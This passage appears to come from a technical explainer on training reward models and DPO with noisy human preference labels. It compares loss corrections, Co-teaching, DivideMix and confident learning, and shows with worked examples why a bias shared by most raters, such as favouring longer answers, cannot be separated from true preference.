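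The new estimator still assumes that errors depend only on the true class, and that each recorded label is more likely to come from its own class than from any other. De Juan and colleagues argue that the first assumption works in practice even where noise may vary between examples. However, it is the wrong assumption for a shared bias. More data would make the estimated error rate in the selected group more precise, but that rate would still not apply to the pairs where the bias works against the better answer.

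### Conservative and robust DPO

Two versions of these corrections exist for DPO. Both need a value for ε. Write L(recorded) for the DPO loss on the label as recorded and L(reversed) for the loss if the label were the other way round. Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses

(1 − ε) L(recorded) + ε L(reversed).

Robust DPO, from Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, uses

[(1 − ε) L(recorded) − ε L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε).

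The conservative loss is a form of label smoothing, a common way to keep classifiers from becoming overconfident. It treats each label as 80% right and 20% wrong when ε is 0.2. The robust loss is the unbiased formula of Natarajan and colleagues applied to DPO. The formulas look alike, but the change of sign matters a great deal. With many labels on the running example, the conservative loss pulls the model toward

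0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.64,

so it applies the noise a second time. The robust loss leads back to 0.9.

| Loss | Model's probability for A, many labels on the pair | Score gap | Model's probability for A, one label favouring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.74 | 1.05 | approaches 1 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Forward correction | 0.90 | 2.20 | approaches 1 |
| Robust DPO | 0.90 | 2.20 | approaches 1 |

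*Where each loss leads for p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, if the model can fit the pair freely.*

Conservative DPO therefore guarantees little about the true preference. When ε is uniform and below one half, it ranks the better answer higher and keeps the model from becoming certain because of one label, but it understates the gap between the answers. Robust DPO recovers the full gap on average. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also classify forward correction as biased because its loss does not average out to the clean loss. This is true of the loss values, but by Patrini and colleagues' theorem, forward correction and robust DPO lead to the same preference.

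For robust DPO, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the trained chatbot's parameters grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε) compared with clean labels, where ε is the flip rate. Reaching the same quality therefore takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 2.8 times at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times at 0.4. The proof requires a uniform, known flip rate and starting answers varied enough to cover the features that matter. The error bound shrinks to zero for chatbots whose scores are linear in fixed features, but not for neural networks in general. In practice, the researchers suggest choosing ε by cross-validation, which means trying several values and testing each on held-out data.

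Robust DPO also makes a larger update for each label, right or wrong. If the model already gives the recorded winner a 90% chance, ordinary DPO pushes the scores further apart with a weight of 0.10, while robust DPO does so with a weight of 0.43. Conservative DPO pushes them back together with a weight of 0.10. Robust DPO relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones among similar pairs, so that the updates from correct labels cancel those from wrong ones.

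If a model memorises each pair separately, nothing cancels, and robust DPO and forward correction end up as certain of a single label as ordinary training does (last column of the table). Feng and colleagues observed this with image classifiers. They gave forward correction the exact matrix to rule out estimation error. Test accuracy rose early in training, then fell until the correction had no advantage over ordinary training. They attribute this to networks learning general patterns first and memorising individual labels later. A reward model that sees each comparison only once or twice has less opportunity to memorise, so the decline may be milder. Still, knowing the right matrix does not guarantee a good result on a finite dataset.

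### Letting the matrix vary with the input

Tired raters and shared biases both produce error rates that vary from pair to pair, so the natural next step is a separate matrix T(x) for each pair x. The equation for the recorded share becomes

q(x) = ε(x) + (1 − 2ε(x)) p(x).

When the flip rate ε varies from pair to pair, each pair has two unknowns, p and ε, and only one equation. An anchor point, which could determine ε for the whole dataset under uniform noise, now determines it only for its own pair. A recorded share of 0.74 fits p = 0.74 with no errors, p = 0.9 with a flip rate of 0.2, and every combination in between. It also fits p = 0.1 with a flip rate of 0.8, in which case most raters are wrong. More labels on the pair would measure the 0.74 more precisely, but they would not separate p from ε.

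A single flip rate per pair may not be enough to model a directional bias. In the earlier length example, 73% of unbiased raters chose A, but 92% of biased raters did when A was longer. Flipping labels at the same rate in both directions can only move 73% toward 50% or past it, so the matrix needs unequal rates to produce 92%. For example, it could flip about 70% of the labels favoring the shorter answer and none of those favoring the longer one. The argument for equal rates no longer applies, because the content of the pair determines which errors are likely.

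Researchers often assume that wrong raters are never the majority. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* requires the two error rates to sum to less than 1 at every input, not just on average. When the two rates are equal, their shared value ε(x) must be below one half at every input. If all careful raters would reject a confident false answer but 80% of actual raters choose it, ε(x) is 0.8 for that pair and the condition fails.

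Even where the condition holds, p(x) can take many values. One remedy is to collect more labels per item. *InstanT* (2023) contains a theorem that three informative labels per item are necessary and sufficient to identify T(x). Methods that work with one label per item need further assumptions, and Yao, Liu and colleagues warn in *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) that such assumptions are hard to check with noisy data alone. This warning also applies to losses that estimate a flip rate for each comparison, such as the flipping-aware loss of Xu, Ye and colleagues.

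Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, argue that people tend to mislabel similar-looking images in similar ways. They train one network to predict the transition matrix T(x) for each input, and penalise it when neighbouring examples with the same recorded label get different matrices. A shared bias easily satisfies this assumption, since raters who favour longer answers will do so in much the same way from one pair of travel answers to the next.

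But the smoothness assumption alone is not enough to detect the bias. A matrix whose error rates are all zero is also perfectly smooth, and it fits the recorded shares if the raters' biased choices count as the truth. To exclude such solutions, Cheng and colleagues also extract "confident clean examples" from the noisy data and treat their labels as true. A shared bias undermines this step, because pairs on which most raters make the same mistake can look just as clean as pairs on which they are right.

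*MIND* (2026) makes the related assumption that errors come in a limited number of modes, each with its own matrix. Picking the longer answer could well be one such mode. However, the proof that the method can recover each matrix requires correct labels to dominate within the mode, so it does not cover a mode in which most raters choose the worse answer.

**Each label comes with a confidence score.** Berthon, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*, define the score as the probability that the recorded label is correct. In the running example, 720 of the 740 labels for A are correct, a confidence of 97%, and so are 80 of the 260 labels for B, a confidence of 31%. These scores supply the information needed to recover the true share of A, which is the 720 correct labels for A plus the 180 wrong labels for B, or 900 out of 1,000.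 Their algorithm has a score only for each example's recorded label, not for both possible labels, so it alternates between estimating the matrix and training the classifier. It also needs anchor points, and it assumes that when a label is wrong, which wrong class it names does not depend on the input. This assumption always holds with only two classes.

This approach can accommodate a shared bias only if the scores take the bias into account. Berthon and colleagues suggest using a neural network's output probabilities as scores. But a network trained on the raters' labels would learn how often raters choose A, not how often they are right to choose it. Raters' own statements of certainty give some information about random error, as the retest showed, but they can also miss a shared bias, because someone who mistakes a confident tone for accuracy may be very sure of the wrong answer.

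**The data have a known causal structure.** Yao and colleagues consider data in which the true label causes the input. A house number determines what a photograph of it will show, so images of the same digit tend to look alike, and a model can group them without any labels. Preference data have a different structure, with or without a shared bias, because the prompt and the two answers exist first and a careful rater's preference depends on them. Grouping similar pairs might separate travel advice from computer code, or long answers from short ones, but there is no reason to expect it to separate pairs where the first answer is better from pairs where the second is.

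Li, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise*, model the input as a cause of the label, which suits comparisons better. They divide the input into a part that determines the true label and a part that contributes to errors. Length bias seems to fit this division, with the substance of the answers in the first part and their length in the second. But it is hard to find, because the recorded labels do not show how much of the preference for length is justified. Li and colleagues guide their model with examples that two networks fit easily, and treat the recorded labels of those examples as true. If most raters favour length, labels that reward length for its own sake will be among the easiest to fit, so the method may treat them as true.

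## How do loss-based selection and confident learning find wrong labels?

Loss-based selection and confident learning both train a model on the noisy labels and flag any label that the model gives a low probability. Unlike a noise-transition model, they pick out individual labels, which a developer can drop, replace or send back to a rater. They work well when wrong labels are scattered, because the model cannot predict them, but much less well when the errors follow a pattern that the model can learn.

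### Patterns first, exceptions later

Loss-based selection relies on the order in which a neural network learns. The main evidence comes from *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017). The researchers gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the images in two training sets. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted their training labels, then fell as they fitted the random ones. The researchers also trained 100 networks from different starting points for one pass through the data. Networks trained on real labels tended to get the same images right and the same images wrong, whereas with random labels the images differed much less in difficulty. Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks first learn simple patterns shared by many examples and memorise the rest later.

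*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) flipped 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and tracked a network's predictions for the mislabelled images. Early in training the network often predicted an image's true class, but later it predicted the wrong label it was trained on. Using an average of the network's past predictions as training targets did not prevent this, because the targets eventually matched the wrong labels too.

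A rough count shows why the network learns in this order. Suppose 800 of 1,000 labels agree with some feature of the input and 200 random flips go against it. The net push on the network's weights is 600 labels' worth in favour of the feature. The flipped labels have nothing in common, so no single change to the weights lowers the loss on all of them. The network has to fit them more or less one at a time, and their loss stays high until it does.

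### Selecting labels by their loss

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, turned this into an algorithm. Two networks with the same design start from different random weights. For each batch of training examples:

1. Each network computes the loss on every example and ranks the batch.
2. Each network selects the examples with the smallest losses.
3. Each network updates its weights using only the examples that the other one selected.

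In epoch T, the networks select a fraction R(T) = 1 − τ × min(T/10, 1) of each batch, and Han and colleagues set τ to the noise rate. At a noise rate of 20%, the fraction is 90% in epoch 5 and 80% from epoch 10 onwards. The networks can use nearly every example at the start because memorisation has not begun.

The networks exchange selections in step 3 because a network that trains on its own selection reinforces its own mistakes. Once it has selected a wrong label, training lowers the loss on that label, and the network selects it again. Han and colleagues compare the exchange to students checking each other's exam papers. The exchange helps with mistakes that only one network makes, but both networks train on the same labels, so both will learn any pattern of error in the data.

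In one test on handwritten digits, Han and colleagues changed 45% of each digit's labels to one particular other digit. Ordinary training classified 57% of test digits correctly, and Co-teaching 88%. Forward correction with an estimated matrix scored 0.2%, below the 10% expected from guessing, presumably because the estimated matrix had the classes swapped. When 20% of labels were wrong and the errors were spread over all digits, forward correction scored 98.8%, slightly better than Co-teaching's 97.3%.

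Co-teaching is sensitive to how much data it drops. In the 45% test, dropping a share of the data equal to 1.25 times the noise rate raised accuracy from 88% to 98%, while dropping 1.5 times the noise rate cut it to 69%. A developer who doesn't know the noise rate has to estimate it. Han and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee for the method.

*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) uses the distribution of losses to determine what share of the labels to discard. The method first trains on all the labels for a short warm-up, which lasts ten epochs on CIFAR-10. It then fits two bell curves to the losses and calculates, for each example, the probability that its loss belongs to the curve with the lower mean. If that probability is below 0.5, the method discards the label but continues to train on the image as an unlabelled example. It trains two networks this way, and each uses the other's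 division of the examples into labelled and unlabelled.

DivideMix also rewrites the labels it keeps. The new target is

w × recorded label + (1 − w) × network's prediction,

followed by a sharpening step that squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Applied to a comparison, suppose the label favours answer A, but the network gives A only a 30% chance. With w = 0.6, the target for A is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72, which sharpening raises to 0.87. With w = 0.3, the method discards the label and uses the average prediction of both networks. If that is also 30%, sharpening lowers it to 16%, and a label for A has in effect become a label for B. This goes further than dropping the label, and does more damage if the network is the one that is wrong.

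### Confident learning on ten comparisons

Confident learning cleans the dataset before the final training run. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) first split the data into four parts. They train a model on three parts, use it to predict the labels of the fourth, and repeat this with the other parts until every example has a prediction from a model that was not trained on that example. Using these out-of-sample predictions prevents a model from simply repeating a label it has memorised.

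The table shows ten invented comparisons. The first answer is actually better in pairs 1 to 5, and the second is better in pairs 6 to 10. Random errors have reversed the labels of pairs 5 and 10.

| Pair | Truly better | Recorded as better | Predicted chance of "first" | Predicted chance of "second" | Loss on the recorded label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | first | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
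| 2 | first | first | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 3 | first | first | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 4 | first | first | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 5 | first | **second** | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| 6 | second | second | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| 7 | second | second | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 8 | second | second | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 9 | second | second | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 10 | second | **first** | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.90 |

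The next step is to set a threshold for each class, equal to the average confidence in that class among the examples with that label. Pairs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 are labeled "first", and their predicted chances of "first" average 0.63. The same calculation for "second" gives 0.66. Separate thresholds compensate for a model that is generally more confident about one class than another, such as cats over dogs in photographs. The two thresholds should be nearly equal when comparisons are shown in random order, as they are here.

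Confident learning then counts an example as truly belonging to a class if the predicted chance of that class reaches the class's threshold. If an example reaches both thresholds, the higher prediction decides. Pair 5 is labeled "second", but its predicted chance of "first" is 0.80, above the threshold of 0.63, so it counts as a "first" mislabeled as "second". Pair 4 reaches neither threshold, so the method leaves it out.

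| | Counted as truly "first" | Counted as truly "second" |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as "first" | 3 | 1 |
| Recorded as "second" | 1 | 4 |

To estimate the noise rate, the method scales each row to sum to the number of labels it should contain, which is five in both cases. The first row becomes 3.75 and 1.25, and the second stays at 1 and 4. The estimate is therefore 2.25 errors in 10 labels, close to the true 2.

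The default pruning rule removes every example counted off the diagonal, here pairs 5 and 10. Another rule calculates how many labels to remove from each class using the scaled counts, then removes those with the lowest predicted probability. Both rules find the two errors, and so would Co-teaching if it dropped the 20% of pairs with the highest losses. If it dropped 30%, it would also drop pair 4, whose label is right but hard to predict.

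In practice, cleaning often removes correct labels. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 20% of labels randomly changed, Northcutt and colleagues found 86 to 88% of the wrong labels, but about a third of the labels they flagged were correct. Accuracy after retraining still rose from about 78% to 91%. They also had people check 500 flagged labels from ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Only 58% were errors, images with several valid labels, or problems with the classes themselves.

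With a simple text model, confident learning flagged some correct labels on sarcastic Amazon product reviews. One customer wrote "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b" and gave one star, but the method suggested the top rating because the model failed to detect the sarcasm. Confident learning detects disagreements between a model and a label and resolves them in the model's favour.

### What each method assumes

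Northcutt and colleagues prove that confident learning finds exactly the wrong labels under four conditions:

- Every example has a single true label.
- The noise is class-conditional.
- Each recorded label is more likely to appear on examples of its own class than on examples of any other. For comparisons with one flip rate, this means ε below one half.
- The model's probabilities may be wrong, but not by enough to put an example on the wrong side of a threshold.

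The condition that each item has a single true label fits photographs better than preferences. In a dataset of pairs like the running example in the previous section, 740 of 1,000 labels favour A and 260 favour B, and 80 of those 260 are honest minority judgments. Both confident-learning thresholds are about 0.62. The model's predicted probability of 0.74 for A exceeds that, so confident learning flags all 260 labels for B and leaves a dataset in which every label favours A. Co-teaching, with its drop rate set to the 20% flip rate, would remove 200 of the 260, leaving A with 92.5% of the remaining labels instead of the true 90%.

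Loss-based selection needs wrong labels to be harder to learn than correct ones, at least for the first few epochs, but it does not formally require errors to be independent of the input. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) ties this difference in difficulty to a condition on the transition matrix, which requires the correct label to be more common than any single wrong one within each true class. When the researchers broke this condition on CIFAR-10 by changing at least half of a class's labels to one other class, some wrong labels had a smaller loss than correct ones.

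That condition is harder to meet with comparisons than the image results suggest. If half the labels in a five-class dataset are wrong and the errors spread evenly, each wrong class gets 12.5%, so the correct label still leads by 37.5 points. If 45% of a class's labels all go to one other class, the lead is only 10 points, as Han and colleagues point out. A comparison has only one wrong answer, so every error goes to it. The relevant image tests are therefore those where each class is confused with only one other. Successes at 60% evenly spread noise have no counterpart in preference data, where a flip rate above one half makes the wrong answer more common than the right one.

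### When the error is the easier pattern

Unlike random flips, systematic errors share a feature, so one change to the weights can lower the loss on all of them together. For example, if raters often choose the longer answer when it is worse, the network can fit those wrong labels by giving more weight to length. It learns this error in the same way and at the same stage as any other pattern that holds across many examples.

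In the length bias described in the opening section, only 38% of raters chose the better answer when it was the shorter one. A model that has learned this bias gives labels for the better answer a loss of 0.97 and labels for the longer answer a loss of 0.48. A method that drops the labels with the highest loss would drop those for the better answer first.

A network may even learn the bias before the preference it distorts, because it can detect length or a confident tone from the surface of the text but needs knowledge to recognise a factual error. If so, stopping training early, which protects against random errors, would end it when the network relies most on the bias.

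Li, Socher and Hoi found a mild version of this problem with images. When labels were wrong only between similar classes, such as deer labelled as horses, the network fitted the errors during warm-up. Most losses were then close to zero, and the two bell curves could not separate correct labels from wrong ones. They added a penalty on confident predictions during warm-up, which spread the losses out so that the curves could separate them again. The penalty slows the network's fitting but contains no information about which of two regular patterns is true. It worked because 60% of the deer in their test were still labelled "deer".

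### Labels from real people

Early studies mostly created wrong labels by flipping clean ones at random. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) instead paid crowdworkers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with three workers per image, to create a dataset called CIFAR-10N. A single worker was wrong on about 18% of images, and a majority vote was wrong on 9%. For a harder test, the researchers built a "worst" set that used a wrong label whenever any of the three workers had given one, so 40% of its labels were wrong.

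The errors were input-dependent. Wei and colleagues grouped the images of each class by appearance and found clearly different error patterns across the groups. They also generated artificial labels with the same transition matrix but placed the errors at random within each class. On the worst set, ordinary training scored 9 points lower with the human errors than with the artificial ones, and forward correction scored 7 points lower. Networks memorised the human errors faster than the artificial ones, which Wei and colleagues attribute to people making mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images.

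Selection methods were more accurate. On the worst set, ordinary training reached 78% accuracy, forward correction 80%, a successor to Co-teaching 83% and DivideMix 93%. DivideMix roughly matched ordinary training on clean labels, but it also uses stronger data augmentation, so its lead does not come from selection alone.

These results are encouraging for input-dependent noise, but CIFAR-10N contains very little shared bias. At least one of the three workers was wrong on 40.2% of the images, so all three were right on 59.8%. All three gave the same label on 60.3%, so they agreed on a wrong label for only about 0.5%.

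*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures how well the methods rank individual labels. It reports the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Labels | Share wrong | Loss after 2 epochs | Loss after 40 epochs | Confident learning |
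|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 20% | 0.999 | 0.93 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker | 17% | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst set | 39% | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100N, one worker, 100 classes | 41% | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, errors to one similar class | 20% | not reported | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100, errors to one similar class | 40% | not reported | 0.59 | 0.69 |

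*AUC for one type of network, from Li, Fan and colleagues.*

Early loss finds human errors remarkably well, but by epoch 40 it finds them much less well. A reward model trained for only an epoch or two would fall in the part of the table where loss works well. Confident learning does about as well as early loss but needs four extra training runs. Those runs may not be necessary. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared many detectors on image and tabular data with artificial and real errors. In most cases, the best detector averaged a model's predictions on its own training examples and measured how far the recorded class scored above the highest-scoring alternative.

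The last two rows of the table are more worrying for comparisons. On CIFAR-100, confident learning scored 0.97 when 60% of the labels were wrong at random, but 0.69 when 40% were wrong and each class had a single wrong alternative. In the second test, 44% of the labels it flagged as wrong were correct. The noise met the method's conditions, since the errors were class-conditional and correct labels were still the majority. The method also needs the model's probabilities to be good enough, and this condition evidently failed, because a 60–40 split leaves them little room for error.

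Li, Fan and colleagues propose a signal that lasts longer. For each example, they look at which weights the label would change, ignoring the size of the change, and compare this with the average for each class. They flag the label if the example fits another class better. On the two datasets where wrong labels named a similar class, the AUC was 0.99 and 0.94, even after the network had finished training. The method depends on classes having typical content, as cats and dogs do. "The first answer is better" has no typical content because the order of the answers is arbitrary, so it is unclear whether the signal would work for comparisons.

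The best evidence on systematic human errors comes from scanned documents. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), seven volunteers spent about two years checking all 400,000 labels in a widely used collection with 16 categories. About 10.5% were wrong, and many of the errors followed a pattern. Of the documents the team moved out of "letter", 84% were memos, and of those moved out of "invoice", 87% were budgets. The team wrote its own category definitions because the original collection had none, and it says the line between letters and memos is often unclear, so some of these errors are open to dispute.

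Larson and Leach found that confident learning was a poor substitute for the manual check, because models trained on the labels had learned the errors and predicted them with confidence. They explain that automated methods need errors to be rare, but that can't be the whole explanation, since confident learning worked well on CIFAR-10N with almost four times the error rate. About 25,000 documents are labelled "memo", nearly all correctly, and some 3,250 memos are labelled "letter", so only about one memo in eight was mislabelled. If those errors had fallen on memos at random, confident learning should have found most of them. More likely, they fell on memos of a recognisable kind, which a model can learn to label as letters.

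The collection contains several hundred copies of a placeholder page that reads "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE". The page belongs in none of the 16 categories, but about three quarters of the copies are labeled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one predicted "advertisement" for all 54 placeholders in the test set. Eleven of the 54 had a different label, so a method that looks for disagreement between model and label would flag those 11 and miss the other 43, although all 54 labels are wrong.

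## What do these methods do when raters share a bias?

When raters share a bias, noise-cleaning methods mostly remove the labels that go against the bias. Some of those labels are random errors, but others come from the few raters who judged correctly. The example below runs 1,000 comparisons through each method. One version of confident learning finds every wrong label, but it relies on an assumption about length that can't be confirmed from the labels.

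### One thousand comparisons

Each pair in the example has a longer answer, a shorter answer and one label. In 700 pairs the longer answer is better, and 90% of the labels are right. In the other 300 the shorter answer is better, and only 20% of the labels are right because most raters pick the longer answer anyway. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose careful raters would agree on every pair.

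A model trained on these labels can tell the two groups apart by their content, perhaps because the longer answers in the 300 pairs repeat themselves. But it learns from the labels only how often raters choose the longer answer, which is 90% of the time in one group and 80% in the other.

| Truly better | Label favours | Number of labels | Right or wrong | Model's probability for the label | Loss |
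|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | Longer | 630 | Right | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Longer | Shorter | 70 | Wrong | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| Shorter | Longer | 240 | Wrong | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Shorter | Shorter | 60 | Right | 0.2 | 1.61 |

In total, 310 labels are wrong. Without cleaning, the model ranks the longer answer higher in all 1,000 pairs, which is wrong for 300 of them.

### Correcting the loss

The anchor-point method takes the flip rate from the pairs on which labels agree most, here the 700, so it arrives at ε = 0.1. For these pairs the correction works perfectly, because (0.9 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 1. For the other 300 it gives

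(0.8 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.875.

The model already gave the wrong answer a probability of 80%, and the correction raises it to 87.5%. The formula treats some of the 20% of labels that favour the shorter answer as random flips, even though that 20% are the only correct labels in the group.

Using the true overall error rate makes the result worse. With ε = 0.31, the formula returns 1.29 for the 300 pairs, which is not a valid probability, and training would push the model's probability for the wrong answer toward 1. The formula would correctly return 0 for the longer answer if the developer used a flip rate of 0.8 for these pairs, but the developer would have to know already that raters are usually wrong about them.

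### Dropping or reversing labels

Here is what remains as loss-based selection drops more and more of the high-loss labels:

| Labels dropped | Labels left | Share of them wrong | Left from the 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 31.0% | 60 right, 240 wrong |
| 70 | 930 | 25.8% | 60 right, 240 wrong |
| 130 | 870 | 27.6% | 0 right, 240 wrong |
| 310 | 690 | 8.7% | 0 right, 60 wrong |
| 370 | 630 | 0% | none |

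The first 70 labels removed are all random errors, so a cautious developer who stopped there would improve the dataset somewhat. The next 60 are all correct, and once they are removed, no label in the dataset favours a shorter answer.

Co-teaching would normally drop a share of labels equal to the noise rate, which is 310 labels here. The overall error rate then falls from 31% to 8.7%, but every label left from the 300 pairs is wrong. A developer who checked a random sample of the remaining labels would still think the cleaning had gone well. Dropping 370 labels leaves a dataset with no errors, but it teaches the model that the longer answer always wins, because the cleaning has removed every pair in which the shorter answer is better.

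DivideMix would probably do similar damage in a different way. It would discard the 130 high-loss labels and replace them with the network's own predictions, which favour the longer answer. This would correct 70 wrong labels but make 60 correct ones wrong.

A more recent method has the same weakness. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 keeps the label as it is, one half ignores it, and 0 reverses it. Their algorithm fits a model to the labels, lowers the weights of labels that strongly conflict with the model's predictions, and refits the model. A label that matches the model's prediction keeps a weight of exactly 1. In the example, the 240 biased labels therefore keep their full weight, and only the 130 labels that favour the shorter answer can lose weight. Luo and colleagues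 prove that their method can find wrong labels even when the errors depend on content, but the proof requires the first fit to point in roughly the right direction already.

### Confident learning with two sets of classes

With the usual classes, "the first answer is better" and "the second answer is better", and the answers in random order, both confident-learning thresholds come to

(630 × 0.9 + 240 × 0.8 + 70 × 0.1 + 60 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 0.778.

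The model gives the longer answer a probability of at least 0.8 in every pair, which is above the threshold. The method therefore treats the longer answer as truly better in every pair and flags the same 130 labels that had the highest losses.

Now suppose the developer changes the classes to "the longer answer is better" and "the shorter answer is better", and leaves the labels and predictions as they are. The thresholds become

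- for "longer": (630 × 0.9 + 240 × 0.8) / 870 = 0.872
- for "shorter": (70 × 0.1 + 60 × 0.2) / 130 = 0.146.

In the 700 pairs, "longer" has a probability of 0.9 and "shorter" has 0.1, and only "longer" passes its threshold. In the 300 pairs, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and only "shorter" passes. Confident learning now flags the 70 "shorter" labels in the first group and the 240 "longer" labels in the second, which are exactly the 310 wrong labels.

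The new classes work because they make the bias class-conditional. Raters record "longer" for 90% of the pairs in which the longer answer is better and for 80% of the pairs in which the shorter answer is better. They record "shorter" for the remaining 10% and 20%. Each label is therefore still more common in its own class than in the other, as the proof by Northcutt and colleagues requires. The thresholds matter because a simpler rule that picks the class with the higher predicted probability would still choose "longer" every time.

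Loss correction also works with the new classes. The formula for unequal error rates, with q as the share of labels for the longer answer, becomes

(q − 0.8) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.8),

which gives 1 for the 700 pairs and 0 for the 300. However, dividing by 0.1 makes any error in q ten times larger. With one label on each of 300 pairs, the share of 80% has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, which the correction turns into 23. Confident learning doesn't have much room for error either, because the model's predictions for the two groups differ by only 0.1.

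The larger problem is that the new classes assume what the developer wanted to find out. They work if the pairs in which the longer answer wins least often are pairs in which the shorter answer is truly better. Raters who truly like length could have produced the same data. In that case, the longer answer is better in all 1,000 pairs, and raters simply make more random mistakes in the 300 (20%) than in the 700 (10%). The labels and the model's predictions would be identical, but the results of cleaning would be very different:

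| | If raters share a length bias | If the longer answer is truly better |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in the data | 310 | 130 |
| Flagged with classes "first" and "second" | 70 wrong, 60 right | 130 wrong, 0 right |
| Flagged with classes "longer" and "shorter" | 310 wrong, 0 right | 70 wrong, 240 right |

Each choice of classes cleans the data perfectly if one explanation is true and badly if the other is. A developer who chose "longer" and "shorter" as the classes when raters truly preferred longer responses would discard 240 correct labels.

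### Two explanations for the same labels

The example has convenient numbers, but the problem is general. Let r(A) be the true score of answer A, and let b(A) be a bonus that every rater gives it for length, tone or some other feature. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ([r(A) + b(A)] − [r(B) + b(B)]).

Unbiased raters whose true score for each answer is s = r + b would prefer A to B with probability σ(s(A) − s(B)), the same as raters with reward r and shared bias b. This holds for every pair, so the two groups are equally likely to produce any given dataset.

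More labels therefore can't separate the two. A statistician who starts out believing that bias is three times as likely as a real taste for length will still believe so after a million comparisons, because each label is equally probable either way. The alternatives also aren't limited to r + b, since any reward r′ fits the labels exactly once a bonus of s − r′ is added to it.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, derives the same equivalence from a model of raters with limited attention. In this model, a rater notices only part of the difference in value that careful thought would reveal between two answers, and also has default tendencies, such as a liking for concise answers or familiar formats. If the defaults amount to a bonus for each answer, a Bradley-Terry model fits the labels perfectly and absorbs the bonus into the reward. Xing also proves that comparisons alone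 can't separate reward, attention and defaults, a problem that a larger reward model doesn't solve.

Researchers who simulate bias build it in the same way. In one experiment, *ABC-Align* (2026) describes each answer by 20 numbers and scores it with a list of true weights. The biased labeller uses the true weights plus a random vector whose size sets the strength of the bias. The experimenters generated both parts and so know them, but anyone who saw only that labeller's choices could at best recover their sum.

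Some biases can be detected. Swapping the order of the answers reveals a position bias, for instance. Uneven attention can make the labels inconsistent with any set of scores. If the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of A beating B and of B beating C are both 1, any set of scores implies log-odds of 2 for A beating C, so a different value would be inconsistent.

Xing tested this kind of consistency on Chatbot Arena, using 15,001 votes on 74 pairings of 32 language models. The best-fitting set of scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained, compared with about 2.5% expected from chance alone. The excess is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but small, and Xing notes that pooling different voters and prompts could also cause it. More importantly, the test cannot detect a plain bonus for length, because r + b is also a perfectly consistent set of scores.

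Researchers in reward learning call this problem partial identifiability. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the set of rewards that fit the feedback equally well the feasible set, and propose choosing whatever performs best under the worst reward in it. For a shared bias, this helps only if the developer can bound the size of b using information from outside the labels. Without a bound, the feasible set contains every possible reward. If the bonuses of any two answers differ by at most 1.5, the ranking of any pair with a fitted gap above 1.5 is settled.

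### Would the simplest explanation be the right one?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't work for inferring preferences. They imagine an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. The observer tries to split this behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. For preference labels, the reward corresponds to r, and the planner is whatever process leads from r to the recorded choice.

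They first prove that any reward fits any behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

Such a planner sounds like a cheat, and a preference for simple explanations might be expected to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation must at least generate the behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations come close to that minimum, because each adds only a few instructions to a description of the behaviour:

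- The person wants nothing and acts this way regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do, and is perfectly anti-rational.

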